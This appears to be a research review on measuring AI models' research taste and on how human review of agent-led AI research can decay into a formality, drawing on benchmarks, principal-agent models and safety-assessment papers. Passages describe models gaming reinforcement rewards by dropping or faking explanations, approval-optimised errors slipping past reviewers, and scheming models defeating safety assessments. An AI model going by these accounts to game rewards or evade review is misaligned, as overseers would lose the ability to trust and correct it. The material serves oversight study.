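The human baseline came from 24 experts with recent experience at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each first got paid time to read up on the topic, then worked under the same limits and with the same programming agent. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline for that task.

The main measure is the compute multiplier,

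multiplier = hours the expert needs to reach score s / hours the model needs to reach score s

where the hours are time on the processor and s is the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert finishes on a score after 40 hours that the model reaches after 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), roughly equivalent to matching the expert's final score after 17 of the 40 hours. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025 the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months (1.7 to 5.0).

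Progress looks faster when measured by the multiplier than by the quality of the final results. Models' final scores relative to the expert's, regardless of time taken, have doubled about every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Much of the recent progress therefore seems to be in reaching good results sooner. That helps a laboratory short of computing power, but it is different from finding something the experts would have missed.

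Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to give quick feedback, and scoring usually takes under ten minutes and has little noise. To see how much this helps, they withheld the scoring method on four tasks, so that models had to build their own measure of progress. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With so few tasks, the drops could be chance. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models, because the experts knew how they would be scored. But research directions rarely come with an agreed score, so the variant without a scoring method is more relevant to an overseer.

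In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn read through, the strongest human experts were also more careful about luck. They first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This does little harm on a task with quick, precise scores, but in a field where A beats B 81% of the time on a single try, it would lead a researcher to drop B after one failure.

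None of the 540 classified submissions from models contained a component that was missing from the published literature, and neither did any from the experts. Most of the better ones combined known methods. This is a reasonable way to win at such tasks, but it means the benchmark hasn't yet tested what happens when progress requires a new idea. Owen and Bye (2026) tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* by asking leading models to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments.

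TasteVal also tests foresight directly. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the description of an experiment, along with earlier results from the same attempt, and asked them to predict its score. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of simply predicting that the last score will repeat and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030. The best model beat the experts at finding good solutions despite this limited foresight. An agent that gets results within hours can make up for mediocre predictions by responding well to those results.

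### Comparing models with what researchers chose

When there is no quick way to score a model's choices, they can be compared with those of human researchers. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for four areas of AI research. They gave agents the literature up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers that human researchers published between January and August 2026.

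For each document, a language model summarised the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Another step checked which of these elements matched, giving more weight to rarer matches. Researchers in the same area do different things, so perfect agreement can't be expected. Zhong and colleagues therefore set the human level at the extent to which the 2026 papers matched one another, which was only about 11% to 14% by this measure.

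The agents reached 18% of the human level on ideas and about 26% on the literature they cited. They found the same problems and motivations much more often than the same concrete approaches. Running up to 17 times as many agents didn't close the gap, and neither did giving them a map of the field.

A low match doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has bad taste, because one that foresaw a better direction than everyone else would match nobody. Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review proposals without telling them the source. The AI proposals fell furthest behind the human papers on expected success, and those that matched no human paper did worst. This is evidence against the agents having found overlooked opportunities, though here again the experts gave their ratings before anyone had done the work.

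Two other features of the test make the agents look worse. Human researchers in 2026 could read one another's new papers and had often started their projects the year before, while the agents had only the frozen literature. The models also included Llama 4 Scout, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which are much weaker than the best models in TasteVal.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, set a smaller task. They gave eight models the goal and results of a recent machine-learning project, along with two possible next steps to choose between. The project's authors had recommended one, and the other came from a similar paper. The 80 pairs came from 19 papers, and each model received every pair in both orders.

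Each model sided with the authors in both orders in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, chose the other direction both times in 15.0% to 36.2%, and changed its answer with the order in the rest. In a human trial, ten participants made 95 choices and sided with the authors 61.1% of the time. They saw each pair in only one order, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but people didn't find the authors' choice obvious either.

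Trehan and Chopra's results are more useful as evidence of whether models disagree with people in the same way than of whether models choose well, because nobody knows which direction would have paid off. Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choice as correct. In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently rejected the authors' direction. They often preferred scaling a method up or testing it more widely to improving or applying it. If that preference is a mistake, an overseer who takes a vote among eight models will often get the same mistake from several of them.

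### Why the tests disagree

The results of these studies differ because the tests define success differently. Taken alone, some results could suggest that AI models have better research taste than experts, and others that the models have almost none.

| Test | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Idea pairs (Wen and colleagues; Mule and colleagues) | Picking the method with the better benchmark results | About 77% after training, in familiar fields |
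| Soundness (Ho and colleagues) | Agreeing with reviewers that a study could answer its question | 74% of weak proposals approved |
| TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn) | Reaching a high score in few processor hours | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert |
| IdeaTaste (Zhong and colleagues) | Proposing what researchers went on to publish | 18% of the human level |
| Choice of next step (Trehan and Chopra) | Agreeing with a paper's authors | 45.0% to 67.5% |

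TasteVal rewards an agent for finding a good answer by any permitted route, including trial and error. An agent could start with one method, try another for an hour, see it fail and return to the first with most of its budget left. The idea-pair tests allow no trials, but they narrow the choice to two methods with a shared goal. IdeaTaste neither narrows the choice nor gives feedback. Models do worst there, which isn't surprising, since the number of plausible proposals is enormous and the test gives credit only for those that resemble research people did.

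Tests that use people's choices as the standard also can't show that a model chooses better than people do. If a field wrongly prefers A to B, a model that correctly prefers B will score worse than one that repeats the field's mistake. TasteVal and the idea-pair tests avoid this by using measured results, but they cover only results that somebody could measure quickly.

The evidence for letting a model choose is good when the aim is fixed and each trial is short and produces a trustworthy score. A trained model is probably also worth consulting on which of two known kinds of method will score better. There is only weak evidence that models would choose among open-ended directions better than human reviewers, and only weak evidence that human reviewers choose well.

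### Payoffs that take years

None of these tests measures a payoff that takes years to arrive. The longest projects in any of them, in the study by Si and colleagues, lasted three months. The tests also don't require a model to choose between whole research programmes, such as two approaches to materials science that a laboratory could spend the next decade on. The value of a programme depends on the people it trains, the work it makes possible for others and what rival groups do in the meantime. Skill at judging the next experiment may not carry over to judging any of these.

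There is little practical experience to draw on. Kanke cites a METR assessment of four leading AI companies, which found no sign that any of them let agents set research agendas or budgets.

A proper test of a model's forecasts would take years. Suppose a model estimates that directions like B have a 10% chance of success, and the overseer wants to know whether the true figure is 4%, which would make A the better choice. Telling the two apart at the usual 5% significance and 80% power takes about 112 completed projects. Each might take five years, and the model would be out of use long before the last result came in.

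Developers could test a model's foresight without waiting years for results by training it only on text from before, say, 2010, asking it to rank the research programmes of that time, and comparing its ranking with what happened afterwards. The cutoff would prevent the model from simply recalling which programmes succeeded. But the model would have had much less to learn from than current ones, and results would be available only for programmes that somebody had funded.

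### Forecasters trained on past results

An overseer can use a forecaster trained on past outcomes to decide which new proposals to approve before their results arrive. But the forecaster learns to favor whatever scored well in those past outcomes, including the things the overseer hoped to avoid by approving proposals in advance.

The choice of training labels alone can make a forecaster favour the wrong direction. The idea-pair studies label each pair only with its winner. If we compared A and B many times and left out the ties, A would win 89% of the time because B usually fails. A forecaster trained on those labels would recommend A and be right 89% of the time, but an overseer who followed it would lose 1.1 units of value per decision. The labels would need to include the size of each payoff, and even then the forecaster would need a very long record to learn from B's rare successes.

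Past scores also reflect whatever researchers did to raise them. A forecaster trained on those scores can therefore lead an overseer to reward the choice of an easy benchmark before the results are in. Farquhar and colleagues excluded highly accurate predictors because of this risk. The record also omits ideas that nobody tried and most of those that failed without producing a paper.

The problem gets worse when a researcher can optimise against the forecaster. Both Wen and colleagues and Mule and colleagues suggest using their models to provide rewards for training other models to generate ideas. Wen and colleagues checked their own system for shortcuts by testing 289 features it might favour. Its accuracy averaged 81% when the winning idea had more of the feature and 69% when it had less. This is fairly robust for a system that only ranks ideas it receives. But some of the larger drops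 involved features such as complexity and specialisation, which an idea generator could easily add to every proposal. An agent trained on the forecaster's scores would be rewarded for adding them, whether or not the ideas got any better.

Training on outcomes can also make a forecaster's explanations worse. Mule and colleagues wanted their models to explain each prediction, so they used reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct answer in the right format. One version stopped explaining partway through training and still received the reward. When the researchers penalised short responses, it repeated the same three or four sentences before each answer. Another version shortened its explanations until they were often superficial, for example that one idea was "more recent" when neither description had a date. Both versions still picked the winning idea more than 70% of the time. A third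 version, first trained on examples of reasoning, kept writing coherent explanations, but a coherent explanation isn't necessarily the real basis for a prediction.

Under the stricter reading of MONA, the overseer has to understand why a step would help, so a prediction alone isn't enough. It is safer to use such a forecaster to decide which proposals people read first or which get a small pilot. The overseer should keep the forecaster's scores out of the researcher's reward and fund a few randomly chosen proposals that the forecaster ranks low, to find out what it is missing.

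## When review of research strategy becomes a formality

An overseer who reads every proposal can still have very little influence on where the research goes. Suppose a researcher proposes A and C and leaves out B. The overseer compares the two carefully and correctly picks A, which is worth 1.1 units less than B. An auditor would find that the overseer chose the better of the two options, and would find the same after a hundred such reviews.

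The researcher may have left B out without bad intentions, either because earlier panels turned down similar ideas or because B never occurred to them. As in the models of delegation, the overseer can't see what else was available. Omitted options are even harder to learn about than rejected ones, because a funder can enter rejected proposals in a lottery but not ideas that nobody wrote up.

A direction can also change through steps that all look reasonable. Imagine a laboratory that spends 40% of its budget on work that is hard to measure. Every quarter, the staff propose moving 3% of the remaining money for that work to projects with clearer benchmarks. They have a good reason each time, and 3% is too little to argue about. After five years, 46% of the money has moved (1 − 0.97²⁰), although nobody decided on a shift that large.

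Similarly, in Anthropic's August study of alignment failures, nearly all the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same published technique. The methods worked, so the convergence may have been sensible. But the monitoring agent checked each method separately against the rules of the experiment, a check that would not have shown how many were alike.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole gave the standard account of this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). Real authority depends on who has the relevant information, so a manager who has the right to overrule a subordinate but never knows enough to do so has only formal authority.

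In their model, some of the possible projects are so bad that picking one at random would be worse than doing nothing. The overseer and the researcher each try to find out what the projects are worth. An informed overseer picks the project that is best for them. An uninformed overseer accepts the recommendation of an informed researcher, because on average this is better than doing nothing. If neither is informed, they do nothing. Before subtracting the cost of becoming informed, the overseer expects

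E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

where E is the probability that the overseer is informed, e is the probability that the researcher is informed, and B is the overseer's payoff from the project that is best for them. The remaining symbol, α, is the share of that payoff the overseer can expect from the researcher's favourite project. The first term covers the decisions that the overseer really makes, and the second covers those that the researcher makes and the overseer signs.

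Suppose the overseer's best project is direction B, with a payoff B of 2.0. The researcher prefers A, which is worth 0.9 to the overseer, so α is 0.45. The researcher is informed 90% of the time. The overseer has 40 hours a week for reviews and needs 10 hours to understand a proposal and its alternatives well enough to overrule it. If five proposals arrive each week, the overseer can be informed about four, so E is 0.8.

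| Proposals a week | E | Overseer decides | Researcher decides | Overseer's payoff per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 80% | 18% | 1.76 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 50% | 45% | 1.41 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 20% | 72% | 1.05 |
| 80 | 0.05 | 5% | 86% | 0.87 |

Above about eight proposals a week, the researcher makes more of the decisions than the overseer, although the overseer still signs all of them. The overseer now overrules the researcher 5% of the time, down from 80%. An outsider could easily think the researcher had learned to write better proposals.

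The overseer may not want to slow down, because they lose control while getting the best results they have ever had. If the budget covers every proposal, the total weekly payoff rises from 8.8 to about 70 as the number of proposals grows from five to 80. Nobody sees that 80 well-chosen projects would have been worth 160.

Aghion and Tirole also give a reason for an overseer to interfere less: a researcher who expects to be overruled has less reason to prepare. Take a simple version where e equals 1 − E and α is 0.9, meaning the two sides want nearly the same thing. An overseer who is never informed earns 1.8, while one who is informed a fifth of the time earns 1.55, so signing without reading can be the right policy. When α is 0.45, the overseer always gains by knowing more. The case for interfering less is probably weaker with AI agents, whose effort depends mostly on their training and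 computing budget.

### How long a steady tilt stays hidden

An overseer who approves most proposals unread needs α to be close to 1, and could try to check this from results. Suppose the researcher's choices have a slight, steady tilt, so that the average project turns out 0.1 standard deviations worse than it should. The standard deviation here measures how much results vary between projects. Suppose also that the overseer knows exactly what the average should be. At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, detecting the tilt takes

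n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² = 784

completed projects. An overseer who had to estimate the benchmark from a comparison group of equal size would need 1,568 projects in each group. If results follow a normal distribution, the tilt means that 54% of projects fall below the benchmark instead of 50%, which nobody would notice in ordinary work.

A group that completes 20 projects a year would need 39 years to finish 784 projects. The loss starts with the first project and adds up to about 78 standard deviations by the last. A smaller tilt causes a larger total loss before the overseer can expect to find it, because halving the tilt quadruples the number of projects needed. A tilt of 0.5 takes 32 projects to detect, by which time the loss is about 16 standard deviations, while a tilt of 0.05 takes 3,136 projects and the loss reaches 157.

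AI agents can finish 784 short projects in days, so this might seem to be a problem only for slow research. But the formula assumes that the projects' results are independent. If any two results have a correlation of ρ, then n projects carry only as much information about the average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which is never more than 1/ρ. With a correlation of just 0.01, even a million projects are worth fewer than 100 independent ones, and the test will detect the tilt only about 17% of the time. Projects that all rely on the same base model or the same assumption could easily be correlated by that much.

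### Why errors in automated research may survive review

Correlated results are part of Bowkis and colleagues' argument that AI agents could produce convincing but badly wrong conclusions about safety without trying to deceive anyone. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people study the next. The final product is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys the new model, which then helps to assess its successor.

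Two of the judgements behind such an assessment are especially hard to supervise. The first is what stand-in tests imply about the real case. Researchers can't safely test how a powerful model behaves when it could do serious harm, so they use stand-ins such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. The second is how to combine many pieces of evidence that depend on one another. People make systematic errors in both, and Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors in agents' work would be harder to find than errors in human work.

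Review becomes a formality mainly because training on human feedback optimises for approval. It makes research look correct to human judges, so the errors that remain are mostly ones the judges miss. Suppose there are 100 errors, half obvious and half subtle, and reviewers catch 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 45 in total. If training removes 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, 50 remain, and reviewers catch only eight or nine. The work has improved, since about 42 errors get past review instead of 55, but the share that reviewers catch has fallen from 45% to 17%. If agents also produce ten times as much research, more than 400 errors will get through.

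Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no human researcher would make them. In one example from the paper, an agent gives a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Later, agents may rely on arguments or concepts that people can't follow. Once agents design the measures of success as well as the methods, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that uses it.

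Correlated outputs are most harmful when someone adds up the evidence. Agents share weights, training data and training methods, their human reviewers share biases, and groups of papers can rest on one assumption. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each suggest a model isn't scheming. Suppose each paper always gives a reassuring result if the model is safe and does so half the time if it is scheming. If we start from even odds, ten independent reassuring results reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten papers use a method that always gives a reassuring result, the probability is about 9%. Another 90 papers using the same method would leave it at about 9%.

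Most sciences recover from errors like these. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a luminiferous aether, until experiments and then special relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Such correction works less well in fields where hypotheses are hard to test, such as psychology. Bowkis and colleagues think it fails in alignment, because an overoptimistic assessment can lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. The agents would therefore have to get the hard judgements right the first time.

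They see two possible ways to do that. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that people can grade and hope the skill carries over, but they can't measure whether it does if they can't grade the real task. Or they could split hard judgements into easier ones, but existing methods have no good way to recombine answers that are uncertain and correlated.

The argument shows how review could fail but gives no estimate of how often it will. The points about approval, unfamiliar errors and correlation apply to overseeing research strategy in any field. The lack of safe feedback is more specific to alignment. A drug company that follows bad strategic advice will eventually see its trials fail and can then change course, although the correction is late and expensive.

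### Judging the output and the process together

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more optimistic about much the same plan. He distinguishes evaluating an output, such as a piece of research, from evaluating the process that produced it, such as the AI system and its training. In practice, most evaluation uses both. A developer can test how agents behave on tasks where people can check the output well, study how that behaviour carries over to other tasks, and use the findings where output checks are weak. Carlsmith thinks such behavioural studies can be very powerful, even without much ability to look inside the models, as long as the models aren't scheming.

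Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of good proposals and 70% of bad ones. If half of all proposals are good, the reviewer's approval raises the chance that a proposal is good from 50% to only 56%. If the agent has instead been right 90% of the time on comparable problems with known answers, approval raises the chance from 90% to 92%. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the agent's record, so the review can be close to a formality without much harm, as long as the record applies to the decision being reviewed.

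The main disagreement is over whether it applies. Carlsmith divides research into work judged by whether a number went up, ordinary science, and conceptual research, where people mostly have to rely on thinking. He considers humanity's record on conceptual research much weaker. He would first automate empirical alignment research, which he thinks people can evaluate fairly well, and use large amounts of it to test and improve the methods for evaluating the rest. This seems like the best available reply to Bowkis and colleagues, because it would use experiments to answer some questions about whether review works. But a choice between long research programmes is closer to conceptual research until results arrive, so it would be among the last things the plan reaches.

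Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could narrow the disagreement. One would take finished research projects too recent to be in an agent's training data, give the agent the early notes and code, and compare what it does next with what the researchers did. Another would have non-experts supervise agents on problems where experts can supply the right answer. These experiments would help show when review catches mistakes, but they would not quickly reveal a direction's long-term value.

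Carlsmith also points out that the same difficulties slow the automation of other research, including work on making AI more capable, so companies have strong commercial reasons to solve them. He doesn't find this fully reassuring, because errors in other research may matter less and the solutions may come too late. If the models are scheming, a good record on easy tasks is also much weaker evidence of how they will do on hard ones.

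In his account, agents that do alignment research as well as the best human experts need not replace human oversight. People could evaluate the work as the agents produce it and step in only when they find a problem. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, those people would have real authority only over the problems they could recognise.

### Who sets direction inside AI companies

In early 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside four leading developers. Kanke reports that METR saw no sign that these companies let agents set agendas or budgets. This is good evidence about who held formal authority at the time, but weaker evidence about who held real authority, because a manager can set an agenda while relying heavily on options and results that agents supplied.

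Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a similar situation within the company. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, but large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to choose, and people were still better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. The typical engineer was already merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. An automated reviewer now checks every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat website.

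Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Various models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's proposal 51% of the time and the later Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, these results don't show that the models choose better than people overall. They are better evidence that newer models are improving. The test also concerned detours within a session, which are much smaller decisions than the choice of a research agenda.

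In one future that Anthropic describes, people continue to set directions and judge results while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. At the lower figure, each person would oversee a hundred times as much work, so the overseer in the earlier example would go from five proposals a week to 500 and could be informed about fewer than 1% of them. Piper (2026) argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to have AI systems do most of the work of developing better AI, with people eventually reduced to reading results and reports. Her article is an opinion piece, but she is right that people can keep the job of setting direction and still lose most of their influence over it.

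METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic is the closest thing to a follow-up of the four-company study, but it covers only one company and is mainly about how much AI speeds up that company's work. According to Lorica, a small team spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed roughly 15 employees and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including, as Mowshowitz notes, the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis might have been the most useful part for judging how much still depends on people choosing what to do.

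In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, said on the laboratory's podcast in November 2026 that AI agents already control part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models and use it to run experiments. Google hasn't disclosed how large that part is. Ten days later, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

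Allocating computing power is a kind of budget decision, so METR's finding from early 2026 may no longer hold everywhere. How much has changed depends on details Google hasn't published. An agent has little influence on research direction if it schedules runs within a project that people chose, but a lot if it decides which of 50 ideas get a run. Kavukcuoglu also said that the laboratory is still far from a full cycle of self-improvement without people, and that it doesn't intend to abandon human supervision completely.

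### What the remedies would reveal

The simplest remedy is to record the options that the researcher rejected, with a reason for each. The overseer can then ask about any of them, and a later reviewer can check whether the researcher keeps rejecting the same kind of option. METR did something comparable with its redacted evidence by publishing a table of the important items that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know that the redacted evidence exists even though they don't learn what it was. However, a record like this can't include options that never occurred to the researcher.

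It is also useless if nobody has time to read it. An overseer with 80 proposals a week can spend half an hour on each, or ten hours on each of four drawn at random. In the earlier example, half an hour is too little to overrule any proposal. The second plan is much better at finding bad menus. If the researcher has passed over a clearly better option in a fifth of all decisions, 14 of these ten-hour audits have a 96% chance of including at least one such case. They take less than a month, while detecting a small tilt from results would take 784 completed projects. The audits do require someone who can recognise the better option before anyone has tried it.

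An overseer can also compare forecasts made in advance with what happened, to find out whether a researcher's expectations are wrong. In Kanke's study, no experiment on a paper ran until every agent working on that paper had committed to its forecasts. If projects with a forecast of 50% succeed 40% of the time, the overseer needs about 194 of them to detect the difference at the usual statistical standards. Forecasts about early milestones would make this faster, but the overseer would learn nothing about B even from perfect forecasts for A and C.

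The overseer should also rank the possible research directions before seeing the researcher's ranking. If the two rankings often differ but the overseer's final decisions nearly always follow the researcher's, the overseer may be learning from good arguments. But if they can't say what changed their mind, the review has probably become a formality. Comparing the rankings with the final decisions is an easy way to estimate who has real authority, and it doesn't require waiting for results.

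Independent proposers are the most direct way to find options that one researcher left out. They also allow a rough estimate of how many options everyone has missed, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one proposer lists n₁ options, another lists n₂, and m options appear on both lists, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

If two proposers each list ten options and five appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20. The lists contain 15 different options, so about five are missing from both. If the proposers share blind spots, their lists will overlap more than independent ones would, and the estimate will be too low.

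Copies of one model are a poor source of independent proposals. Kanke's teams, in which two copies of a model drafted experiments separately, didn't propose measurably better experiments than a single agent. The differences between models were much larger. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol supplied two-thirds of the experiments that the reviewing models judged both non-obvious and beyond the original paper, a share 48 percentage points higher than that of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. An overseer would probably see a wider range of options by asking human researchers and models from different developers.

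Periodic review of the whole portfolio is the only one of these remedies aimed directly at gradual drift. Reviewers need a manageable summary of the research, but whoever writes the summary decides what they see. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about letting an agent select a few key papers. They suggest having an agent write a few new research outputs that capture the findings of a large body of work. They would score these outputs by how well a separate agent can use them to predict the original conclusions. This would save reviewers a lot of time, but if the original papers share an error, a faithful summary will repeat it.

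Reviewers can depend less on a summary if they draft their own budget allocation before seeing the current one. In the laboratory that moved 3% every quarter, hard-to-measure work has fallen from 40% of the budget to 22%. If outside reviewers would still give that work 40%, the laboratory has to defend the whole change at once, which it never had to do in a quarterly review.
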